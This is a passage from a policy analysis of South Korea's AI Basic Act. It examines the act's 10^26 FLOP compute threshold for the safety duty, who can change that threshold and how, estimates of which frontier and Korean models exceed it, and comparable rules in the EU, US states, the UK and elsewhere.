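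This enforcement process is mostly on hold for now. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year from 22 January 2026, during which it will generally not investigate or impose fines except in serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. The period was still running at the start of December 2026. Unless the ministry breaks its promise, the period will last until at least 22 January 2027, and it may run longer.

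Shin & Kim say the grace period also suspends corrective orders, while Eichen warns that the ministry can still issue them. Both can be right, because the grace period is the ministry's own policy and does not remove its powers under the act. Without investigations, though, the ministry will have little basis for an order.

The safety duty has applied since January 2026. A developer that did nothing during the grace period would have been in breach throughout, and the ministry could order it to comply once the period ends.

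## Who sets the compute rules and who can change them

The National Assembly made the Korean safety duty depend on training compute but left the number to the government. The president and Cabinet can change the 10^26 figure by amending the Enforcement Decree, without a vote in the Assembly. The science minister decides in the Safety Notice which operations count. In the EU, the Commission can revise its own threshold unless Parliament or the member states object, while in California and New York the legislature has to pass a new law.

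### Delegation and its limits

Under Article 75 of South Korea's constitution, the legislature can put a principle in an act and authorise someone else to fill in the detail, provided the act defines specifically what it delegates. The AI Basic Act delegates many of its technical details, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* shows the usual wording in the list of high-impact fields, which ends with other areas "as prescribed by Presidential Decree". Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* says a presidential decree also sets the compute thresholds for the safety duty.

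The act sets no minimum or maximum for the compute threshold, so the government can choose 5 × 10^25 or 10^28, for example. Replacing compute with another measure, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, would require an amendment to the act, because the Assembly delegated only the power to set a compute standard.

The decree's technology and risk conditions already stretch this delegation, because neither is a measure of compute. A Korean court can refuse to apply a decree that conflicts with the act, but only if the conflict comes up in a case. The two conditions narrow the duty, so the companies they help have no reason to challenge them.

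The counting rule may be more vulnerable to legal challenge. BSA describes Article 32(3) as delegating to the notice the methods of carrying out the duty, but the choice of which operations count arguably determines who has the duty. Unless the decree lets the minister decide this, a developer that is over the threshold only because of the compute used for its synthetic data could argue that the minister has no power to count that compute.

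### What each layer requires

| Layer | Who adopts it | Consultation and review | Binding? | How long a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act | National Assembly | Committee and plenary votes; the president can veto | Yes | Months to years |
| Enforcement Decree | President, after a Cabinet vote | Public notice, normally 40 days; regulatory and legal review; vice-ministers' meeting | Yes | Two to three months from formal notice |
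| Safety Notice | Minister of Science and ICT | Public notice, normally at least 20 days; regulatory review of new burdens | Yes, within the delegation | Weeks or months in principle; the first version has taken far longer |
| Safety Guideline | Ministry of Science and ICT | No fixed procedure | No | As soon as the ministry publishes it |

A presidential decree is largely the work of a ministry, whose officials draft it, consult other ministries and publish it for comment. The comment period is generally 40 days, with exceptions. Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported the full 40 days for the original AI decree. A legislative bulletin from Shin & Kim (2026) lists three unrelated draft decrees that ministries opened for comment in one week of August, for about 22, 40 and 42 days.

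The Assembly can amend the act quickly when the parties agree. The Korea Legislation Research Institute lists two acts, from October 2025 and January 2026, that changed the text before it took effect. The Assembly passed the second on 30 December 2025, and the government promulgated it three weeks later. But a bill can easily stall before it passes, as the first consolidated AI bill did in 2023. Ten members can file a bill, and Kim Seong-won and nine colleagues filed one to amend the AI Basic Act in August 2026.

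The guideline is the easiest to change. Seoul Shinmun, a daily newspaper, reported in September 2026 that the government was already revising its guideline on high-impact AI, eight months after the act took effect. Baker Botts notes that the guidelines are not binding but are meant to shape how the act works in practice. A developer that follows the ministry's method for measuring compute is unlikely to face an investigation for doing so, but a court could still prefer a different method.

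### The decree and the notice so far

On 8 September 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT took its draft decree to the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across government. The ministry published the draft notices and guidelines on 17 September and accepted comments on the whole package. Bae, Kim & Lee expected formal notice and review in October and November, and a final decree by the end of the year.

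The formal notice period for the decree began on 12 November 2025. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, so developers had the final text only one day before the duty began. But they had known the threshold since September, and the consultation did not change it.

The government has amended the decree once since then, and the amendment does not appear to have changed the compute test. Shin & Kim report that the ministry published the draft on 21 May 2026, took comments until 19 June and planned to bring it into force on 21 July. The main changes concerned help for people who have difficulty using AI, public procurement, start-up investment and research institutes. The articles Shin & Kim list do not include Article 24, which contains the compute test. BSA still gave 10^26 as the current figure in late August, as did ZDNet Korea on 14 November.

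The amendment is still a useful guide to timing. It was due to take effect 61 days after formal notice, while the original decree was signed 70 days after notice. The steps after the comment period took about a month for the original decree and were expected to take about as long for the amendment.

The Safety Notice has moved more slowly than the decree, although it should be easier to adopt because it does not go to the Cabinet. The ministry took comments on the first draft until 21 January 2026 and released the non-binding guideline the next day, when the act took effect. In August, eleven months after the first draft, it was still consulting on a new draft of the binding notice. ZDNet Korea's November account of the duty relies on the act and the decree and mentions no final notice. It is unclear whether the ministry has adopted the August draft, changed it or postponed it.

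BSA wanted a delay, arguing that companies would otherwise have to prepare documents, risk assessments and reporting procedures for rules the government might soon replace, and then do the work again. It also asked for a new consultation once any amendments to the act were settled. BSA had gone further in December 2025, when it urged the government to suspend all the duties in Articles 31 to 36.

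The argument for delay is fairly strong for incident reporting, where a company has to build a system and train staff. It is weaker for counting compute, because the safety duty already applies. A developer near the 10^26 threshold has to add up its compute now, and a delay would leave it without a binding rule for doing so. BSA itself complains that the scope is uncertain, and postponing the notice would prolong that uncertainty. The ministry could adopt the counting rule now, with the definitions BSA asks for, and hold back the reporting rules.

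### The study group and the strategy committee

The ministry launched a study group on improving the act on 31 March 2026. Jenny Lee (2026), in *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*, described it as an early review, begun weeks after the act took effect. According to Digital Today, the group has more than 40 experts, nominated by academic bodies, industry associations, civic groups and the strategy committee. It has three subcommittees, one for academia and the legal system, one for industry and one for civil society, and combines their results in plenary meetings.

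The plan was to identify problems in the first half of 2026 and work out solutions in the second. BSA is a member of the group and wants the compute test removed. It expects the group to review the test and who should bear the duty, but Digital Today's report on the launch does not mention compute. In a statement that BSA quotes, the ministry said that some of the comments it had received would require further changes to the act or the decree.

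The group can only recommend changes. The ministry could adopt a proposed new compute threshold by amending the decree, but dropping compute as a criterion would require the National Assembly to amend the Act.

*AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (Kim, 2026) reports that the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for AI legislation on 6 November. Under the framework, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law, or its lower-level rules, before proposing a new act, wherever that can deal with the problem. The committee was reacting to a sharp increase in AI bills. Assembly members had filed 477 bills that mentioned AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years.

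This makes a separate frontier AI act less likely and a change to the compute test in the decree or notice more likely. The committee also wants rules for business to clarify existing standards rather than add duties. Defining "material contribution" in the notice would fit that aim well, but lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not, because it would impose duties on companies that now have none.

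As an exception, the committee favours quick legislation if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or fundamental rights that existing law cannot handle. A second exception is defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act exempts. The committee wants ministries to consider a separate law for this area, which could have its own compute test or none. Ministries will use the framework as policy when they draft bills, but it does not bind the Assembly.

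### The EU's power to revise its figure

The EU set its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in the AI Act itself, but the Commission can change it by delegated act. Under Article 51(3), the Commission does so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

A delegated act resembles a Korean decree, except that the legislature can veto it. After the Commission adopts one, either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block it by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. That power began in August 2024 and ends after five years unless they let it continue. South Korea's Assembly can criticise a decree but can overrule the government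 only by amending the act.

The Commission had not used its power to revise the threshold by August 2026, although the number of models above it was growing. Regulators may leave a threshold unchanged for years even when they can revise it quickly.

The EU's rules for counting compute are in the European Commission's guidelines, which the Commission can rewrite without Parliament or the Council. It opened public consultation on the current version in April 2025 and published it about three months later, in July. These guidelines do not bind companies, and neither does the Korean guideline, but South Korea's main counting rule is meant to be in a binding notice.

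### California and New York

California's legislature wrote the 10^26 threshold into SB 53 and kept the power to change it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. It must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that the developer is covered.

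The department has less power under SB 53 than a state agency would have had under the vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the agency set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. Under SB 53, the department can publish a report, but the legislature doesn't have to act on it.

New York's RAISE Act also sets its compute threshold in the statute. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and ZDNet Korea reports that the state has begun registering the companies the law covers. An agency can normally make rules to carry out a statute but cannot change a figure in it, so revising the threshold would require another act.

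New York amended the RAISE Act's definition of a frontier model only three months after the original act. The governor and legislative leaders had agreed on changes before the original act was signed, so this timing is a poor guide to how long a contested amendment would take.

### Raising the threshold tenfold

Suppose regulators in South Korea, the EU and the two states want to raise their thresholds tenfold. The threshold would rise from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in South Korea and the two states, and from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in the EU. On the cost assumptions used earlier, a training run at the Korean threshold would then cost about $1.4 billion instead of $140 million.

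In South Korea:

1. The ministry drafts an amendment to Article 24 of the decree and consults other ministries.
2. It publishes the draft for comment, normally for 40 days.
3. The draft goes through regulatory review and legal review.
4. The vice-ministers' meeting and the Cabinet approve it.
5. The president signs it and the government promulgates it.

In the EU:

1. The Commission drafts a delegated act and consults experts from the member states.
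2. It normally takes public comments for four weeks.
3. It adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council.
4. If neither objects within three to six months, the act is published and takes effect.

In California and New York:

1. A member introduces a bill. In California, the department's annual report may prompt it.
2. Committees and then both houses vote on it.
3. The governor signs or vetoes it.

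The Korean change could take effect ten weeks after formal notice. The European change would probably take six months to a year, including drafting. In California, a bill that followed the department's first report would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, since most new laws there take effect in the January after they pass. A two-thirds vote in both houses could bring it into force immediately.

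An outdated compute threshold would do the most damage in the US states, because it is hardest to change there and developers whose models exceed it cannot avoid the rules. In the EU, they can rebut the presumption that the threshold creates, and in South Korea they can rely on the law's technology condition.

### Leaving out synthetic data

The Korean minister could keep the compute threshold but stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. The minister could make this change in the Safety Notice after a comment period of at least 20 days, without going to the Cabinet. If the notice is still a draft, the ministry only has to change the text before adopting it. The ministry could also put the exclusion in the guideline immediately, but developers would then be relying on advice that conflicts with a draft rule that counts preprocessing.

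The Commission could rewrite its guidelines, but it would have to explain why it was departing from Recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute, and the EU's Court of Justice might disagree. California's law does not mention synthetic data, so the legislature could add a sentence or leave the courts to decide. New York's new office might be able to settle the question by rule, because such a rule would interpret the definition without contradicting it.

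A change to the counting rule can have much the same effect as a change to the number. If synthetic data accounts for a share *s* of a model's full compute, leaving it out raises the threshold for that model to

effective threshold = 10^26 ÷ (1 − *s*)

If 30% of the compute were excluded, a developer could use about 1.43 × 10^26 FLOP in total before the duty applied. In the earlier worked example, which already excluded the failed run, leaving out the synthetic data took the model below the threshold. Raising the threshold to 1.43 × 10^26 FLOP would require Cabinet approval, but the minister alone could give some developers the same relief through a clause that few people outside the industry would notice.

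### Speed, certainty and control

The case for delegation is that hardware and training methods change faster than legislatures can amend laws. The Ministry of Science and ICT said in November 2025 that it wanted a flexible framework and would use the comments it received to keep the rules current as AI develops. Estimating compute is also technical. Few legislators could say whether repeated calculations or rejected training text should count, and there is little reason to make them vote on it.

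Companies mostly care about certainty, and BSA objects that each additional layer of rules makes compliance more complicated and the law less predictable. But the harm from a fast change depends on its direction. A developer loses nothing if the threshold rises to 10^27 in ten weeks, but if it fell to 5 × 10^25 in the same time, a model designed to stay below 10^26 could become covered. The government could avoid most of this harm by applying a lower threshold only to training that starts after the change.

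Objections based on democratic control come from opposite sides. Kim and Omaar (2025), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argue that compute thresholds and similar requirements burden companies without making them more accountable. They want the Assembly to begin by restructuring the act. Others feared the government would use the decree to weaken the act the Assembly had passed. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Sangeun Lee, 2025) reported complaints that the draft left AI "effectively unregulated".

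The second fear has some basis, because the technology and risk conditions can exempt a model from the duty the Assembly passed. The Assembly allowed this by leaving the standard to a decree, and the conditions may be sensible. But elected members never voted on them, and they matter more than the choice between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26.

It would be better for the Assembly to decide all the conditions and leave the number to the decree and the counting rules to the notice. South Korea could also adopt an annual review like California's, since no article in the AI Basic Act is devoted to reviewing the threshold. If the ministry had to report to the Assembly each year on the number, the counting rules and the models they covered, members would at least know when a change to the number or the rules had released a developer from the duty.

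## Which models pass the Korean threshold, and whether compute is the right test

When the safety duty took effect in January 2026, the South Korean government believed that it applied to no model anywhere. By then, outside estimates put at least two models above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the leading models of 2026 are probably well above it. South Korean models are far below it. Some critics say that compute is a poor measure of risk, while others say that the duty covers almost nobody.

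### The government's statement

On the day the act took effect, Jie (2026) reported in the Korea Herald article *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the government believed "no existing AI models, either in Korea or abroad, meet the criteria". The quoted words are the newspaper's paraphrase of the government's position. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at the Ministry of Science and ICT, had briefed reporters on the act two days earlier.

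The statement covers both foreign and Korean models. It refers to all the criteria, not just compute, so it could be true even if some models were above 10^26 FLOP, provided they did not meet the technology or risk condition. It has no legal force, and a developer still has to decide for itself whether the duty applies. The government took an equally narrow view of high-impact AI, saying that no domestic service yet fell into that category.

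It is unclear whether the ministry has since named any model as covered. Developers send their safety results to the ministry and do not have to publish them, so the duty could apply to a model without the public knowing.

### Outside estimates

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the Korean threshold. That run produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In a separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP, with estimates up to about mid-2025, Epoch AI gives 4.6 × 10^26 for the earlier Grok-3. It rates that estimate as high-precision and bases it on training time, available hardware, and statements by xAI and Musk. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, eleven months before the government's statement.

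Other estimates are much less certain. The same list gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a probable range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25, is inferred from its benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of up to that size, GPT-4.5's actual compute could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26.

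Estimates for the models of 2026 are even rougher. A calculation on the forum LessWrong, under *My picture of the present in AI*, puts the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud at about 10^27 FLOP. It assumes a cluster of either 200,000 H100 chips or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, with a peak of 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Three months at 40% utilisation would give about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The cluster size is a guess based on how much power each company had, but the models would fall below the Korean threshold only if the result were more than 13 times too high.

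| Model | Estimated training compute in FLOP | Compared with 10^26 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos and Spud | About 10^27 each | 10 times | Rough guess from cluster size |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | 5 times | Largest known run |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 times | High |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 times | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% | Low |

The January statement is hard to reconcile with the Grok figures on compute alone. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, xAI would have to exclude more than three quarters of Grok-3's training compute to get below the threshold. Grok-3 more plausibly fails the technology condition, because xAI had already replaced it with Grok 4. But Grok 4 was only about six months old in January 2026, and it would be odd to say it was not state of the art.

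The ministry may have counted only models whose developers had officially disclosed their compute, or it may have read the technology and risk conditions very strictly. If it read them strictly, the duty could continue to apply to no models for as long as the ministry keeps to that reading. Either way, the statement is a poor guide for a developer releasing a new model in December 2026.

The number of models above the threshold is likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 depending on investment and on how many companies compete at the frontier. By 2030 the median projection is 235 and the conservative one is 61. The projection counts all versions built on the same original training run as one model, so a regulator that counted each version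 separately would have more models to oversee.

These figures contradict a common description of the Korean rule. Min, a privacy lawyer, predicted in an opinion piece on the 2025 draft decree, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, that "very few models will ever meet the criteria". That was fair for 2025, but on compute alone it is unlikely to stay true for long.

### How far below the line Korean models are

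South Korea has a national project to build foundation models that do not depend on foreign ones. The government gives the selected teams chips and data, and evaluates them every six months until 2027 to reduce their number. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) reports the ministry's August announcement that Epoch AI had put models from all four teams on its list of notable models. A model can get on that list by being widely used, highly cited or the best at some task, so being listed does not imply a large training run.

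Two of the project's first large models, from around the start of 2026, have published figures that are detailed enough for an estimate. SK Telecom describes its A.X K1 as a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, trained on about 10 trillion tokens. LG AI Research's K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and LG trained it on about 11 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives:

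A.X K1: 6 × 3.3 × 10^10 × 1.0 × 10^13 ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP

K-EXAONE: 6 × 2.3 × 10^10 × 1.1 × 10^13 ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The Korean threshold is about 50 times the first figure and 66 times the second. Both figures cover only pre-training, but even if later training doubled A.X K1's total, it would reach only 4% of the threshold. Treating all 519 billion of its parameters as active would be wrong, and would still give only 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The teams' newer models may well be larger, but a model trained with ten times A.X K1's compute would reach only a fifth of the threshold.

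Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If SK Telecom's training compute grew at that rate after A.X K1, it would reach 10^26 FLOP around the middle of 2028.

A.X K1 and K-EXAONE are also well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Even if South Korea cut its threshold to a tenth, to match the EU's, neither model would meet it.

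### Measurability, timing and small firms

Supporters of a compute threshold say that developers can measure compute and know it early, and that small firms never use enough to be affected. Their argument also depends on compute being a reasonable guide to what a model can do, which is its most contested part.

Developers can measure their own training compute, but outsiders often can't. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, of which nine have high-precision estimates, 14 have low-precision ones and ten are speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, have no number.

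This makes it hard for the ministry to check a developer's assessment without asking for its records. The ministry can at least tell whom to ask, because a run of 10^26 FLOP needs a very large data centre. Epoch AI tracks such data centres through satellite images and building permits. A company could hide the exact total, but probably not its capacity to train a model of that size.

Knowing early whether a model will cross the threshold is also an advantage, though a smaller one now that developers do more training after the main run. A developer that decides late on another round of reinforcement learning would still know before starting it that the model was about to cross the threshold.

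The threshold protects small firms well today, but this protection will weaken as computation gets cheaper. If the cost of computation falls by 30% a year, a training run at the threshold, which costs about $140 million on the earlier assumptions, would cost about $34 million four years later. Far more companies could afford that, though the technology condition should exempt many of them and the government can raise the threshold by decree.

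### Does compute still track capability?

Models trained with more compute generally get better benchmark results. Epoch AI uses this link to infer training compute from test scores, and its average error, a factor of 2.2, suggests how loose the link is. In one check, Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores that DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, had used 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when it had used 1.0 × 10^24. A developer that achieved the same efficiency at a larger scale could need only about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP to build a model whose scores suggested 10^26.

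More training compute also does not always produce a more capable model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI had pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' training improvements.

Distillation widens the gap further because a small student model can learn from a large teacher without using as much training compute. If the teacher's developer has the safety duty, somebody has at least examined the source of the student's abilities. But the student may lack the teacher's safeguards, and its developer may be a different company in another country. The teacher's developer may not have the safety duty if it keeps the model to itself.

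A training-compute threshold does not count the compute a model uses to reason at run time. Models can now work through a problem at length before answering, which often gives better answers without any change to the model itself. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and a thousand times as much to write a million. A company could therefore make a model considerably more capable by letting it reason for longer, and the model would stay below the threshold.

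But models need training to make good use of that time, and the Korean total almost certainly includes the reinforcement learning that provides it. It is unclear whether that training uses enough compute to matter. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

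A difference of 22 points is large. Epoch AI's capability index gives o3 a similar score, 147. Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year on that index since September 2024, and the best reasoning models 14. At 6 points a year, a gain of 22 would take more than three and a half years. Nobody has published o3's training compute, so it is impossible to say how much of this gain a compute threshold would have captured.

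The two further Korean conditions can only exempt models from the duty, so they do not help with any of these cases. They are a good answer to the complaint that a compute threshold catches harmless or outdated models, but they do not address the complaint that it misses dangerous small ones.

### The 2026 evidence on training efficiency

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's own measurements of how well its models predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss. For a test text of *N* tokens it is

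log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the last term is for token *N*. A lower figure means better predictions.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, plots these figures against the models' release dates. Until early 2026, log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability that models assign to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17% a year.

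The data alone cannot show that training methods have improved so much that compute no longer matters, because the fall in loss could also come from more compute. If methods had not changed and loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as in the earlier example, the annual growth factor of compute would have to rise to about its seventh power for loss to fall seven times as fast.

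If OpenAI's pre-training compute had been growing fivefold a year before 2026, it would then have had to grow about 78,000-fold a year. That is implausible, so better methods would have to explain most of the change. But if it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, the required growth would be about 17-fold a year, which a company with a lot of unused capacity might manage briefly.

There is some support for the second possibility. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research along with its spare compute. On that account, both causes contributed. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put more weight on efficiency and therefore called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute."

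Gains in training efficiency weaken a fixed threshold mainly for models just below it. OpenAI's newest models probably used far more than 10^26 FLOP, so a rule at that level applies to them however efficiently the company trained them. But if efficiency explains even part of the acceleration, a developer with 9 × 10^25 FLOP can build a much more capable model in 2027 than in 2025, and the Korean duty will not apply to either. METR's analysis covers one company and provides little evidence of how fast smaller developers are improving, which a regulator would most need to know.

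Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Unlike compute, perplexity would take account of better training methods. But Kaplan, the chief science officer at Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. GPT-4o and o3 would therefore score about the same, whereas a count of cumulative compute at least includes o3's extra training.

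Lorica reports that Anthropic has a related worry: a limit on pre-training would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. A legal test based on loss would also need an agreed sample of text that no developer had trained on, and OpenAI uses its own code as its sample. South Korea would be unwise to replace its compute threshold with one based on loss now, though it could ask developers to report both measures.

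### Inputs and harm

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objects to any regulation based on compute. It argues that compute measures how much computation a developer used for training, not what happens when people use the model. It adds that a threshold suited to language models could miss powerful vision models, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems. Small adjustments to a model can also greatly increase its impact with very little compute.

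By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified no image model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Korean threshold of 10^26. An image generator that produces convincing fake photographs therefore falls outside the safety duty in Article 32. South Korea deals with that risk mainly through its labelling rules for generative AI, which apply whatever the training compute, so the gap matters less than it would without them.

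The risk condition is the act's main response to the criticism that compute doesn't measure harm. The decree uses compute to choose which models to assess for harm, which is more reasonable than treating compute itself as the danger. The weakness is that developers make this assessment themselves.

ITIF would drop compute from Article 32 and have the AI Safety Institute test models after release. The institute would examine AI in sensitive sectors, record failures and publish its findings. This would be a good way to find out whether a hospital's system gives some patients worse advice than others, because such problems often appear only in use.

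Testing AI already in use is a poor way to deal with a model that can help someone build a weapon. The harm may happen before the institute tests the model, and if the developer has published it for download, nobody can take it back. The institute would also need to decide which of thousands of models to test first. Compute is a simple way to choose, and ITIF does not offer an equally simple substitute. The two approaches fit together quite well, since developers of very large models would assess them before release and the institute would test a wider range of AI in use.

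### Too few systems, and none of them Korean

Other critics think the duty should reach further. Min describes the act as largely an empty shell and expects most of the effective regulation of AI to come from privacy law. Critics made similar complaints while the decree was a draft, and South Korea's human rights commission warned of gaps, though mainly because of unclear wording.

Article 32 is meant for rare and very large risks, and the act has other rules for AI in hiring, lending or medicine. Someone harmed by a small loan-screening program needs those other rules to work, and lowering the compute threshold would do little to help them.

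All 33 models on Epoch AI's list would meet a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but most are now old enough to fail the technology condition. None of the 33 is Korean. Lowering the threshold would mainly add new, efficient models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which the present rule misses.

No Korean developer seems to have the duty, because the threshold is meant for the largest models in the world and Korean companies train smaller ones. The text treats Korean and foreign companies alike, though the outcome looks suspicious in a law that also aims to build up the domestic industry. In practice, foreign companies bear the compliance costs, while Korean developers gain no experience of the safety work they may need by 2028. The government could address this without changing the threshold. It already pays for the national project's chips and evaluates the teams every six months,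 so it could add a safety assessment to that evaluation.

The gap below 10^26 needs a different remedy. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, reports that the bill Kim Seong-won and nine colleagues filed in August would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that powerful models already pose such threats, and that current law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate safety system for high-risk models. Their argument overlooks Article 32, perhaps because that provision has had little visible effect.

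If the ministry could designate models, it could act on a dangerous model that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or on a distilled one that used far less. Developers could then no longer tell from their training plans alone whether the duty would apply. The EU accepts that uncertainty by combining a compute threshold with designation by the Commission. South Korea could do the same, keeping the 10^26 test as the automatic rule and adding designation with published criteria and a chance for the developer to respond.

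## Compute tests considered in the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada

The British, Australian and Canadian governments have each proposed duties for developers of general-purpose AI. Only the British proposal, from February 2024, named training compute as a way to choose which models to cover, and it appears to have set no numerical threshold. Canada's bill and Australia's first plan would have covered every general-purpose model, regardless of training compute. In November 2026 Australia announced a law for frontier AI companies, but it has not decided how to define them.

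### Britain's "dynamic thresholds"

The Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to a public consultation, on 6 February 2024. Its general policy was to let existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, such as medicine or finance, under five shared principles. The government thought this might not be enough for "highly capable general-purpose AI", its term for systems that perform well at a wide range of tasks. A&O Shearman's *What is in store for UK AI* attributes this to the fact that regulators often act against the organisations that use AI, which may be poorly placed to understand or reduce the risks of such a system.

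A law aimed at developers needs a test that can be applied before anyone uses the model. According to Mayer Brown's *UK government response to AI regulation consultation* (2024), the UK government proposed "dynamic thresholds" that it could change quickly as AI developed. It could base them on forecasts of a model's capabilities, using training compute and benchmarks in areas where high capability could mean high risk. Ropes & Gray's *UK government develops its AI regulation framework* also lists training compute and how risk may develop from a system's capabilities as factors.

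None of these accounts gives a number of operations or a rule for counting them. It is also unclear how the government would have combined compute with capability. Suppose it had chosen a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and is no help with weapons would meet only the compute test, while a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and is very helpful would meet only the capability test.

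If a model had to meet both the compute and capability tests, the law would cover neither a harmless model above the compute threshold nor a dangerous one below it. If one test were enough, it would cover both models. If the government instead used compute to decide which models to test for capability, it would test the harmless model but not the dangerous one. The reference to forecasts suggests a fourth possibility, in which compute gives an early estimate of capability and benchmark results later correct it. That would be close to the EU's rebuttable presumption.

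The UK government did not propose a law, so it never had to choose. Its press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, said the response made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few organisations developing these systems. Mayer Brown reports that the government would legislate only if existing measures were no longer adequate and it could reduce the risks in a targeted way. A&O Shearman mentions licences and permits before release as possible requirements. Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation* expected an update by the end of 2024, but Labour won a general election that July.

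### British plans since the election

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the new government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Compute would have been one way to define "most powerful", but no bill followed. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

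The best-known private member's bill on AI has no compute test either. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced it in November 2023 and again in March 2025. It would have set up an AI authority and required any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to appoint a responsible officer, whether the business trained a model with 10^26 FLOP or only used another company's chatbot.

On 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and called for a government AI bill. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee asked for protections across the whole AI supply chain and a single regulator able to enforce them. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that regulation should be proportionate and target the development and uses that pose the greatest risks. The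 announcement does not propose using compute to identify them. A law covering the whole supply chain would not need a compute threshold to define its scope, though it could use one to assign the strictest duties.

Two weeks later, the government kept to its existing approach. Lord Wood of Anfield said in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that existing regulators would deal with most AI systems at the point of use. He neither ruled out nor announced a separate rule on frontier models.

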